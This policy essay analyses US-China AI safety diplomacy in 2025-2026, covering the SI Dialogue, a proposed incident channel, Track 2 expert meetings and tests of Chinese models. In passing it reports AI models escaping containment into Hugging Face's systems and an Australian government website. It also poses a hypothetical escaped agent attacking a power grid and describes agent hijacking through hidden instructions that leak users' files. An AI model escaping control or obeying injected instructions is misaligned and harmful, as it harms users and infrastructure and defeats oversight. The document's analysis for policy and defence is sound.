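After Trump returned to office in January 2025, his administration was "relatively lukewarm" about a broader safety dialogue, in Geopolitechs' words, and dealt with China on AI mostly through disputes over chips and computing power. The next official session on AI took place in September 2026, 28 months after Geneva. Xiao Qian, deputy director of a security studies center at Tsinghua University, called the gap "remarkable" given how fast the technology was developing (Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*).

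### Mythos and the Beijing summit

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos, had found previously unknown security flaws in software, and that it would not release the model to the public. It gave selected organizations access so they could repair their systems first. That group has since grown to 150 organizations in 15 countries. Anthropic included no Chinese institutions, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, turned down a Chinese think tank's request for access. MacCarthy and Schonander call the announcement the turning point for reviving the talks.

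Mythos gave the two governments a shared problem. Criminals could use such a model to attack banks in any country, no matter where the model was developed. Singer expected Chinese companies to have comparable models soon. If they released them openly, as Chinese companies usually do, Washington could not control who used them.

There is good evidence that Mythos mattered to the Americans. In the CNBC interview where he announced talks between the "two A.I. superpowers", Bessent spoke of a "step function jump" in ability with Mythos. Beijing's motives are less clear, since it had already signaled after Geneva that it wanted to continue talking. Bessent thought China was interested in guardrails because the United States was ahead, according to *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026). The Capitol panel took place in the same weeks, but Sanders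 and his guests probably had little to do with the talks, because AI already seemed to be on the summit's agenda by then.

Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in mid-May, but accounts of the talks differed. Bessent spoke of a "protocol" to keep powerful models away from nonstate actors. Trump told Fox News it was "a little hard" to agree on guardrails with a competitor, but added that "we want to have some guardrails". On 19 May, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun confirmed that the leaders had agreed on a dialogue between the two governments (Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026)). He did not mention nonstate actors or any other specific topic. The White House had made no formal announcement by then.

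Four months passed before the officials met. In June the US government ordered Anthropic to restrict foreign access to Mythos and to Fable 5, a version of Mythos with extra safeguards, but it later lifted the order for Fable. In July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model nearly as capable as the best American ones. People in Washington suspected that Chinese developers had trained their models on the outputs of American ones, a technique called distillation, and Bessent suggested sanctions against Chinese AI companies. China's Commerce Ministry accused the Americans of double standards. A Chinese government database listed an alleged backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and the technology company Alibaba banned its staff from using Claude.

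Xiao warned on 3 September that such exchanges could undermine the dialogue before it began, and criticized both governments. Washington wanted to discuss shared risks while treating Chinese AI as a strategic threat. Beijing had "yet to articulate publicly a clear agenda" or specific objectives, which let the Americans shape most of the proposed topics. Xiao works at a Chinese state university, so this mild public criticism of Beijing carries more weight than it would from an American. The Chinese government may have had an agenda that it kept private.

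### The talks in New York and Washington

According to Chen (2026), in *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue*, the September talks were supposed to be the first in Trump's second term to deal only with AI, with Bessent leading the American side. Instead, officials discussed AI at the eighth round of US-China trade negotiations, in New York on Sunday 20 September. Vice Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese delegation, and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, joined Bessent. In July there had been a rumor that Beijing would send Cai Qi, one of the Communist Party's most senior leaders, which would have suggested a broader political conversation.

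The state news agency Xinhua mentioned AI in a single sentence at the end of its report on the trade talks, published by China Daily as *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Four days later, a Commerce Ministry spokesman said the two sides had held their first AI dialogue "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism" (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)). It was not their first AI dialogue overall. Bessent called the New York meeting "very successful", according to CNA's *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'* (2026). Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that Bessent had focused on creating a channel for AI incidents.

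Using the trade negotiators avoided part of the problem in Geneva, because Bessent and He were natural counterparts and their teams already met often. Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai had noted the advantage of such a frequent and stable channel, but expected it to pull the dialogue toward trade issues such as export controls. That is a risk for anyone who wants to keep safety separate from chips. The trade teams also have no special knowledge of AI, and it is unclear whether any technical experts took part, because Xinhua named only He, Bessent and Greer.

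Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. Late on the Friday, the White House announced the results in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The two countries had created a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, and had agreed to set up a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". China's State Council published nearly the same text a day later. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both versions, which differ in two places:

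- The White House wrote of "super intelligence" throughout, and the State Council wrote of "AI".
- The White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026", and the State Council promised it "in November 2026".

The difference in dates hardly matters, but the name could cause more confusion. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general, so the SI Dialogue is not specifically about superintelligence in the sense that Tegmark and Zeng used at the Capitol. The White House said the two leaders had agreed to use the new term, CBS News reported, but the Chinese government evidently did not feel bound to use it. Neither text defines the technology that the dialogue covers.

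A week before the announcement, 29 House Democrats had written to the administration asking for a permanent channel for AI emergencies. They got something close to it, but Bessent was already working on it when their letter arrived, so they probably deserve little credit. The agreement included none of the shared standards or red lines they had also requested.

According to *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026), Greer, a member of Trump's team, said that the summit had produced "no specific new AI developments", and Trump intended to leave AI regulation "exactly where it is". Greer's remark seems to conflict with the fact sheet, unless he thought the negotiators had already settled the channel in New York. Xi, by contrast, said that AI must develop under human control (*China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’*, 2026).

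### Bessent's speech and the Shenzhen meeting

Bessent gave the fullest American account of the dialogue on 10 November, in a speech in New York to the National Committee on US-China Relations, a group that promotes contact between the two countries. He said the dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command". He said they had also agreed to create a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. But he said Americans should "harbor no illusions" about their differences with China, according to a Reuters report, *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

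Xinhua's coverage of the same speech was much friendlier. Shi and Liu's *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China* (2026) quoted Bessent on the friendship between Trump and Xi and mentioned the new AI dialogue, which it said the two countries were "currently establishing". It left out the tests, the incident channel and his warning about illusions. The article covered the whole evening, so the omissions may not mean much, but China's official summary of the September agreement did not list Bessent's topics either, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

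Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders. They held hands and hugged briefly, but did not resolve the disputes over AI chips and export controls (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Trump told the summit that he opposed global regulation of AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes, 2026, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*). These positions are compatible, because two countries can make a deal without global regulation.

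Trump and Xi agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" and talked about superintelligence without defining it, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The columnist Catherine Thorbecke noted in December that Trump gave no details of the guardrails. Bessent gave one detail on CNBC the day after the meeting, saying the two leaders had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He added that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions" (Faisal, *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*, 2026).

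If Bessent described it accurately, this understanding covers far more than the Biden-Xi statement, which was only about nuclear weapons. It is also vaguer, since an officer who spends a few seconds approving an AI's list of targets is "involved", and nobody has said which military actions are "major". More importantly, neither government put the understanding in a written statement after the talks, according to Voice of America. Xi's public call for human control of AI is consistent with the understanding but doesn't specifically address weapons, so for now the understanding is best treated as one participant's account of a private conversation.

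It is also unclear whether the SI Dialogue held the exchange it had planned for November. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, EconoTimes reported that the governments had not announced a separate date for it. They may have counted the leaders' conversation as the exchange. Trump and Xi should have another chance to discuss AI in December, when Reuters expects them to meet at the G20 summit in Miami.

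### How an incident channel would work

Bessent has explained only the basic idea, that each government would quickly tell the other about a serious incident involving its own AI models. In practice, the company running the model would probably notice the problem first and tell its government. Officials would decide whether the incident was serious enough to report and how much to reveal. They would then warn their counterparts, who would have to decide whether to believe the warning and pass it on to the people defending the affected computers.

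Such a channel could be useful if an accident looked like an attack. Suppose an American company's AI agent escapes during a test and starts breaking into a Chinese power company's computers. Chinese engineers see an intrusion from the United States and have little time to work out who is behind it. A quick message explaining the accident and how to stop the agent might prevent retaliation. Xiao worries about this kind of case because governments that distrust each other tend to assume harm is deliberate.

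Commentators have compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone", but a nuclear launch is much easier to define than an AI incident. Neither government has said what would trigger an alert, and two recent incidents show how hard that is to decide. In one, an OpenAI model escaped into Hugging Face's systems, and the defenders contained it with help from an open-source model made by Z.ai, a Chinese company. In the other, in June, another OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics website. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached any individual patient's records.

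Neither incident is known to have harmed China. Under a rule that required the governments to report only incidents that threaten each other, Washington could have kept quiet about both. That rule would be easy to accept, but Beijing would learn nothing from near misses that a Chinese laboratory might repeat. A rule that covered any serious loss of control would require Washington to tell Beijing about weaknesses in the systems of American companies and allies, which would tempt officials to decide that an incident was not serious.

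Xiao would like the two countries to communicate about major safety incidents, unexpected behavior by frontier models, large AI-enabled cyberattacks, failures of critical infrastructure, and vulnerabilities. Vulnerabilities are probably the hardest to agree on, because intelligence agencies use unknown software flaws to spy, so a government whose AI finds one has a reason to keep it secret.

The phrase "its models" is also a problem because Chinese companies publish almost all of their models for anyone to download and modify. If a criminal in a third country uses a modified Chinese model to attack an American hospital, Beijing may not know about it and may not accept that the model is still its own.

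It is equally unclear who would staff the channel. Trade officials negotiated it, but they would not be the first to recognize a runaway agent or know how to stop one. Xiao describes an "expertise-authority gap", in which companies and universities have most of the knowledge while governments have the power to manage a crisis. As a first step, Xiao suggests emergency contact points at the relevant agencies in each country. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that the leaders' support produces "a channel rather than a process" unless agencies can evaluate models, define thresholds and authorize follow-up.

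The governments also haven't said whether the recipient of a warning must reply within a certain time, keep the information secret or hold off on retaliation, or whether the sender must answer technical questions. Christopher LaRoche argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, according to an EconoTimes summary, that the countries lack shared criteria for giving notice and a common understanding of how to respond. A government that had launched a deliberate cyberattack could also use the channel to call it an accident.

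The channel would still help a little in an emergency, because each government would know whom to call. But a government may well ignore a warning it does not trust from an office it has never dealt with, so the two sides would need to practice using the channel.

### Judging the record

The number of meetings is the most favorable measure of the talks. Trump and Xi met three times in 2026 and discussed AI each time, whereas in 2025 the official dialogue had lapsed. But they also had wars, tariffs and farm exports to discuss, and Geneva is still the only official session known to have dealt entirely with AI.

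The talks have produced little in writing. The two governments have never published a joint document on AI, only separate statements that largely match. The nuclear statement limits what they do with AI, while the September texts commit them only to talk and to set up the channel. But expectations were low. In July, MacCarthy and Schonander thought it unrealistic to hope for the crisis mechanism with agreed red lines that the analyst Paul Triolo had suggested. Two months later the governments agreed to a channel, which is roughly Triolo's mechanism without the red lines. The talks have produced no agreements of the kind that Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wanted, which would constrain China's AI development and, to a modest degree, America's.

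There is no public evidence that the talks have changed how either country builds, tests or uses AI. Both governments took AI security more seriously in 2026. Trump issued an executive order and a memorandum on it in June, and Xi devoted one of the four parts of a speech in Shanghai to it in July. But both steps came before the New York session, and Mythos is probably a better explanation, at least for Trump's. A change in military practice might stay secret, so the lack of public evidence is less informative about military use.

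Just before the Shenzhen meeting, the US administration tightened its restrictions on exports of advanced AI chips to China, BigGo Finance reported. Xiao had advised both governments to avoid new sanctions and technology restrictions right before a dialogue. MacCarthy and Schonander would reply that export controls do not belong in safety talks and need not disrupt them. The leaders met as planned, which is some evidence that talks and export controls can coexist, though Beijing could still retaliate by sharing less.

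Singer thinks the talks have a better chance than they did in 2024 because China now takes the most extreme risks more seriously. His main example is Shanghai AI Lab, which developed its own tests for such risks and got results that Jack Clark, a cofounder of Anthropic, said were similar to his company's. This is better evidence about Chinese researchers than about the officials who negotiate for Beijing. Singer wants the talks to focus narrowly on how to test models for extreme risks, which is fairly close to what Bessent plans. Beijing publicly naming the same topic, or sending people from a lab like Shanghai's to discuss it, would be a more convincing sign of change.

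Xiao sees the main obstacles as political, since experts from the two countries already discuss many of the technical questions in unofficial dialogues.

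## What unofficial meetings of US and Chinese experts have produced

American and Chinese experts began a regular series of private meetings on AI in October 2019, more than four years before their governments held official talks. Diplomats call this kind of meeting Track 2. The participants are scholars, company staff or former officials, and none represents a government. The meetings have produced glossaries, joint statements and a lot of personal contact, but it is much harder to show that they have changed what either government does.

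### How unofficial dialogue is meant to work

An idea is supposed to travel from a private meeting into policy in four steps:

1. Experts from both countries discuss a problem in private.
2. They agree on wording, such as a definition or a list of things AI should never do.
3. They brief officials in their own capitals.
4. The governments adopt the idea, in an agreement or in their own rules.

In the Brookings podcast episode *From Geneva* (2026), R. David Edelman, a former US official who takes part in one of these dialogues, explained why they appeal to governments. He said that officials have no time for "100-hour dialogues" or 50-page studies, and that experts can explore ideas while governments keep "total deniability". An official can use part of a proposal or ignore it, and nobody can say that the government offered it.

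Officials can also raise their own ideas in unofficial dialogues. China cut off military talks with the United States in 2022, after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan. Sarah Beran, then the top China official on Biden's National Security Council, said in NPR's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026) that in unofficial dialogues the administration "floated some ideas" about who should meet and what they should discuss. It then negotiated through formal channels, and Biden and Xi agreed in 2023 to resume the military talks. Beran is about to lead an organization that runs such dialogues, so she has a reason to praise them, but she also knows them firsthand from using them in government.

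Participants publish many of their texts, and organizers often report that they briefed officials. There is usually no evidence showing whether those briefings led to a policy. Officials rarely say where they got an idea, and the deniability that makes these meetings attractive also hides any influence they have. Organizers, who need funding, have an incentive to claim more credit than they deserve.

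### The Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue

The longest-running series of unofficial meetings on AI is between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy. Brookings staff proposed it at a Tsinghua forum in July 2019, and the two teams first met that October. Xiao, Sun and colleagues count 14 rounds so far in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (2026). The teams met in neutral countries, and online during the pandemic, and two private foundations provided funding.

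Participants described their methods in Brookings' *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025), the transcript of a public webinar. Chris Meserole, who helped start the series, said they published nothing about it for the first few years, to take the pressure off. Early on, each team wrote memos on how AI systems can fail, which showed both teams that their counterparts understood the dangers. Meserole explained that each country has a reason to cut corners if it thinks its rival doesn't understand the dangers and will rush ahead.

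Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution designed war games for the group. She wrote scenarios about military AI accidents in which nobody could tell which country had caused them. In later games, Americans and Chinese played on the same team, which let them discuss escalation, even nuclear escalation, without first having to defend their own side.

The teams' main published work is a glossary. At the ninth round, in Munich in February 2024, they discussed its first six terms, including "autonomous weapons systems" and "human-machine interaction". They set official American and Chinese definitions side by side instead of negotiating a common one. This is a modest step, but a shared promise of "human control" means little if the two governments define it differently. Xiao Qian of the Tsinghua center was encouraged by the example of the five main nuclear powers, which took ten years to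 produce a joint glossary of nuclear terms.

Xiao also conceded that political tension had limited the group's progress, and said new sanctions made the meetings harder. Schneider pointed out that the United States had published policies on military AI while the group was still waiting for comparable Chinese documents. When a journalist asked how the two countries' military uses of AI differed, she replied that nobody in the dialogue could speak for either military. So the group can clarify how experts think, but it can't supply facts the Chinese military keeps secret.

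### Did it lead to the 2024 nuclear statement?

The dialogue's best claim to influence is the Biden-Xi statement on human control of nuclear weapons. Several participants have linked the two. Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official who headed the American team, said he was "proud" that the presidents had endorsed a principle the experts agreed on. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who took part in unofficial talks on military AI, went further, telling NPR that the statement was "only possible by years of quiet dialogue".

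Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, published in April 2024, reported a common understanding among the experts that humans must control "the final decision to use nuclear weapons". The presidents' statement seven months later contained a nearly identical principle.

But the United States already held this position. The Pentagon's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review had promised to keep a human "in the loop" for such decisions. If the dialogue made a difference, it was probably by helping Chinese officials see that the principle was safe to accept. Nobody has published a Chinese memo showing this or named an official whose mind the dialogue changed. In the report by Xiao and colleagues, Sun Chenghao attributes the nuclear statement to the two presidents and calls unofficial dialogue "an important supplementary channel".

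MacCarthy and Schonander say diplomats negotiated only the announcement. If so, the experts might have done the groundwork, or the statement might not have needed any. The dialogue probably helped somewhat, but Shanahan's claim that the statement was impossible without such talks goes well beyond the evidence.

The official talks in Geneva in May 2024 reflect less well on the expert meetings. Weeks earlier, Brookings had suggested topics for the talks, including attacks on critical infrastructure and the release of dangerous pathogens, and hoped that official and unofficial talks would "inform one another". Yet after nine rounds of expert meetings, the two government delegations still arrived with different agendas. Ryan Hass, who directs the China center at Brookings and takes part in the unofficial dialogue, later called the Geneva session "shambolic" and "diplomatically unprepared".

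### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

The other major series is more public and less focused on the military. Four scientists started it in 2023: Yoshua Bengio of Montreal, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua. The Safe AI Forum, a nonprofit that takes no money from AI companies, runs the meetings. Most of the details below come from the series' own page, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*.

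| Meeting | Main proposal | Participants or signers include |
|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, near Oxford, October 2023 | Coordinated research and policy to prevent unacceptable risks | Bengio, Yao, Zeng, Tegmark |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Red lines that AI systems must never cross | Hinton, Yao, Xue, Zeng |
| Venice, September 2024 | Emergency agreements, proof of safety from developers, research on verification | Bengio, Yao, Xue, Zeng |
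| Shanghai, July 2025 | Mandatory safety testing and "verifiable" red lines | Hinton, Yao, Xue |
| London, April 2026 | Joint prevention of AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse | Bengio, Yao, Russell |

The Beijing red lines are the series' most influential text. They cover AI that copies or improves itself without explicit human approval, seeks power, deceives its creators, helps people build weapons of mass destruction, or carries out cyberattacks. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* presents the list as unfinished, to be extended at later meetings. The signers included the chief executive of the Chinese company Zhipu, now called Z.ai, and the head of research at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Their signatures are evidence that some people who build AI in China are concerned about losing control of it, but do not show that their companies observe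 the red lines.

At Venice, the scientists went into more detail about enforcement. Their text, published in Noema as *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, proposed that developers show their own country's authorities that a system will not cross the red lines. Countries could then refuse market access to products that fail to meet global standards. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) reports that participants in London warned that, within a year, people with little technical skill would gain some state-level cyberattack abilities.

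After the Beijing and Shanghai meetings, the scientists presented their statements to senior Chinese officials. The organizers say that officials in Beijing "expressed enthusiasm" for the red lines. Expressing enthusiasm does not bind officials to anything, and the organizers report no commitment that followed. Sanders's call for "AI redlines" two years later and some of the traits his superintelligence bill would ban resemble the Beijing list. But many campaigners were using the phrase by then, so the resemblance does not prove that he got the idea from these meetings.

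### Company meetings and newer channels

In January 2024 the Financial Times revealed that staff of three North American AI companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere, had met Chinese experts in Geneva in July and October 2023. The governments knew about the meetings, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Artificial intelligence, secret summit between US and Chinese companies*. Firstpost's *US-based AI companies like OpenAI, Anthropic have been secretly engaging* (2024) describes the Chinese participants as representatives of Tsinghua and other state-backed institutions, so the Chinese side was not mainly corporate, despite Il Sole 24 Ore's headline.

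The participants in Geneva published no joint text, so outsiders cannot judge what they achieved. Any trust they built was limited, since Anthropic later shared Mythos with no Chinese institutions.

AI has since become a topic in many older dialogues. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, which Beran will lead, held the eighth round of its series on the digital economy in Beijing in October 2025. Former officials, academics and industry experts discussed semiconductors, among other subjects, and published their conclusions as the *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025). According to Global Times' *Third China-US Track 1.5 Dialogue held in Beijing* (2026), AI was also on the agenda of a "Track 1.5" meeting in Beijing in August 2026, which included both Chinese government representatives and outside experts. Samm Sacks, the technology policy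 specialist, attended several more unofficial meetings in Shanghai and Beijing that summer.

Zeng helped launch AIR Net (2025) with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University. It is an international network of researchers, not a US-China dialogue.

### What Xue and Zeng have signed

Zeng has signed many statements about AI. They include Tegmark's 2023 pause letter and Krueger's statement on extinction risk, according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China*. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wants a worldwide halt to superintelligence and was looking for encouraging examples, but it is easy to check who signed. Zeng also signed the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Statement on biosecurity risks*, which covers the dangers of combining AI with the life sciences. Xue signed fewer statements, including those from Beijing and Venice.

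In October 2025, Tegmark's Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be built safely and the public strongly supported building it. This is evidently the statement that Zeng told Sanders he, Xue and Tegmark had all backed. Sanders and Casar's bill goes further, with a permanent ban, so Zeng and Xue's support for the statement does not imply that they support the bill.

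The statements from the International Dialogues are better evidence of agreement than open letters, which people can sign without negotiating the wording. Participants drafted the statements together over several days and published them in both English and Chinese. However, three of Sanders's guests had been signing one another's statements or working on them together for years, so the four people who agreed at the Capitol panel did not all reach the same conclusion independently.

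### What the Pugwash meetings can and cannot prove

Supporters of unofficial dialogue often cite the Pugwash Conferences, where American, Soviet and other scientists discussed nuclear weapons from 1957. Rethinking Security's *Pugwash dialogue across divides* (2025) repeats the common view that the conferences laid the foundations for several major treaties. Rani's *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile* examines whether this was true of the 1972 treaty that strictly limited defenses against nuclear missiles.

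The American scientists argued that such defenses were dangerous because a country facing them would build more warheads to get through. In a crisis, each side would also be tempted to strike first, because its defenses could more easily stop a weakened enemy's retaliation. Soviet scientists supposedly accepted this argument at Pugwash and used it to persuade their leaders to agree to the treaty.

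Rani found strong evidence that some Soviet scientists changed their minds. The head of their delegation was deeply skeptical in January 1964 but more sympathetic later that year, after further informal meetings with Americans. Two Americans who saw him before and after those meetings credited them with the change. There was no evidence that the conferences produced the idea itself, which the Americans had brought with them.

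The evidence that the scientists changed Soviet policy is weak. They had access to top leaders, including Leonid Brezhnev, but almost no record survives of what they told them. Soviet leaders also wanted an arms control success and may have concluded that missile defense would not work anyway. Rani thought it about equally likely that the scientists' argument was crucial and that Soviet leaders would have signed without it. She still called the case a "big win", and a commenter reasonably objected that this was hard to reconcile with even odds. Another commenter warned against choosing a case because it was famous for succeeding. Rani replied that she wanted to know how much a dialogue could achieve at best, not what a typical one does.

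Kubbig (1996), in *Communicators in the Cold War*, is more confident, crediting the Americans with "a radical change in the Moscow leadership's position". But he thinks the large conferences were not enough by themselves. A smaller US-Soviet study group, which the Harvard biochemist Paul Doty led on the American side, allowed more effective cooperation. By that standard, the Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue, with its small, consistent teams, is better designed for influence than a conference that ends in a public statement.

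Soviet officials initially hoped to use Pugwash for propaganda, and they monitored their delegation. The monitoring may have helped, because the people who reported on the meetings also carried the American arguments home. Something similar could happen if Beijing watches its scholars closely. But any success Pugwash had came when Soviet leaders were already inclined to make a deal, and the Soviet scientists had unusually good connections. Xue, Zeng and Yao are among the leaders of China's AI safety institute, according to MIRI, which gives them some access to officials. Whether anyone passes their arguments on to Xi is unknown.

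If there is only about an even chance that the most celebrated precedent changed policy, nobody should be very confident that unofficial AI dialogue has. Such dialogue also costs little, so it could be worth continuing even if the odds were much lower.

### What a public panel adds and loses

The Capitol panel, which was livestreamed, lacked most of the features that participants in private dialogues value. Meserole credited dinners and side conversations with building trust, and Sacks told NPR that people speak "more candidly" when they don't have to reach a public consensus. Xue was more guarded at the Capitol than in 2024, when he signed a privately drafted statement that set red lines against self-improving AI.

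A public event also removes deniability, and proposals that rivals make in public can look like tactics. When American AI companies called in September for a global agreement to slow down, the idea "did not go over well in China", NPR reported. In Washington, the panel drew Xue and Zeng into a partisan fight, which could discourage American scientists from attending even private meetings.

The panel's main advantage was that it addressed lawmakers and the public, whereas organizers of unofficial dialogues mostly try to reach diplomats and security officials. Congress would have to pass any American law on superintelligence, and voters choose its members. Anyone can also check what Xue and Zeng said, while outsiders have to trust the participants' accounts of a closed meeting. Guest and Williams warn in *Topics for track IIs* that private AI dialogues could spread technical know-how or reveal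 a country's capabilities. The panel was unlikely to do either, because speakers on a livestream have good reason to stick to what is already public.

Neither format works well unless governments are interested. Scott Kennedy, who takes part in a dialogue at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, said unofficial talks can "buy time" and prepare the ground but cannot make up for a lack of leadership. Kyle Chan of Brookings stressed the need for a "green light from the top in China", according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). A lawmaker who invites Xue or Zeng again could ask what Chinese officials did with the red lines the scientists presented in 2024.

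## The case for consulting Chinese experts, premise by premise

The best argument for inviting people like Xue and Zeng to speak to American lawmakers has four premises:

1. Some AI risks cross borders, so a safety failure in China can harm Americans.
2. Lawmakers can learn things from Chinese experts that they could not easily learn otherwise.
3. Contact with Americans strengthens the people in China who favor caution.
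4. Experts can share safety knowledge without handing a rival an advantage.

Learning and influence are separate benefits, so the argument needs only one of them, but it needs both of the other premises. If Chinese failures stayed in China, Americans would have much less reason to ask about them. If every useful exchange also made Chinese AI stronger, the exchanges might not be worth having.

### Could a failure in China harm Americans?

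In July, Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) told Moonshot's Kimi K3 to break into a simulated corporate network. The attack had 32 steps and would have taken a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed it in one of ten attempts and reached step 17 on average, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The best American models averaged 28.5 steps. In another test, which involved turning known flaws in the Chrome browser into working attacks, those models ran code of their own choosing in an average of 20 of 41 cases, while Kimi K3 never did.

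However, Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying. The testers had switched off the safeguards on the American models to measure their full ability, but the public gets those models with safeguards on. A criminal might therefore get more help from a weaker Chinese model that cooperates than from a stronger American one that refuses.

Moonshot also planned to publish Kimi K3's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, within days of the test. Anyone with the weights can run the model on their own computers and bypass its safeguards, as CAISI (2026) pointed out in its assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from Z.ai. GLM-5.2 also helped develop cyberattacks and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did. In a report on seven Chinese developers, CNAS (2026) warns that such systems can do harm even without any action from Beijing.

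Americans who build products on Chinese models also risk agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email and an AI agent that reads them follows them, perhaps by sending the user's private files to the attacker. CAISI found DeepSeek's models more vulnerable to this than leading American ones, and CNAS says agents built on DeepSeek are 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions. But GLM-5.2 appeared to resist hijacking better than other open Chinese models CAISI had tested, so Chinese developers can evidently improve.

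These were all tests, not attacks on real Americans. In the clearest case of an AI accident crossing a border in 2026, an American model, made by OpenAI, got into an Australian government website. That incident supports the claim that one country's failure can become another's problem, but it's a better argument for other countries to consult American experts than for Americans to consult Chinese ones.

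Western companies can have bad safety practices too. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave its top grades to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but put the French company Mistral last and dropped Elon Musk's xAI from fourth place to seventh. (Tegmark founded the institute, which campaigns for regulation.) In *10 key insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring*, by the Beijing AI safety consultancy Concordia AI, risk stayed low for the GPT and Claude models, while for DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax it spiked early and then declined. The highest risk score across all developers rose over the year by 31% for cyberattacks and 50% for loss of control.

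A China hawk can accept all this and conclude that Americans should secure their own computers and avoid Chinese models. Better defenses would work against attackers of any nationality and would not require Beijing's consent. But nobody can recall a model once its weights are public. People in China make the most important decisions about a Chinese model, such as how to test it and whether to release it, before that point. Americans therefore have an interest in those decisions, though whether Chinese experts invited by a senator can influence them is a separate question.

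### What Xue and Zeng told Sanders, checked against other evidence

Zeng's account of China's rules on humanlike AI for children is well supported. If anything, he understated the rules, since Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* describes an outright ban on AI partners for minors.

Xue was also right that Chinese companies have made voluntary safety commitments. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under China's industry ministry, published a set in 2024 that 17 companies signed. Z.ai also joined the international pledges AI companies made in Seoul that year. Two years later, its GLM-5.2 model was helping testers develop cyberattacks. This doesn't prove that Z.ai broke a promise, since the Seoul pledges left companies a lot of freedom to decide which risks were unacceptable. But it suggests that lawmakers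 who hear about a commitment should ask what it requires and who checks compliance.

*Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) is the most informative study of the rules themselves. Researchers who read both languages compared 30 Chinese and 14 American documents from governments and companies. They describe a Chinese requirement, which Xue left out, that companies whose AI services could sway public opinion file their algorithms and a security assessment with the Cyberspace Administration. This is the nearest Chinese equivalent to the safety standards that Tegmark wants American companies to meet before they release a product.

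Siddiqui and colleagues found that Chinese tests focused more on politically sensitive content and less on abilities that threaten national security. A 2024 safety standard mentioned the use of AI to make chemical or biological weapons, but a later draft dropped the reference. CAICT's own tests put hazardous chemicals in the same category as gambling and pornography. That approach tests whether a model produces forbidden text, whereas the question in the American documents is whether the model makes a weapon easier to build than an internet search would.

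Tests of Chinese models are consistent with this. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot model, was heavily censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. Kimi K3 went along with simulated cyberattacks. Xue told Sanders that China has a "multi-layer system to regulate AI risks", and a listener could easily have assumed that it was about as strict on hacking as on politics. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argues that parts of the Chinese state's idea of AI safety are "fundamentally unsafe by the standards of freer societies".

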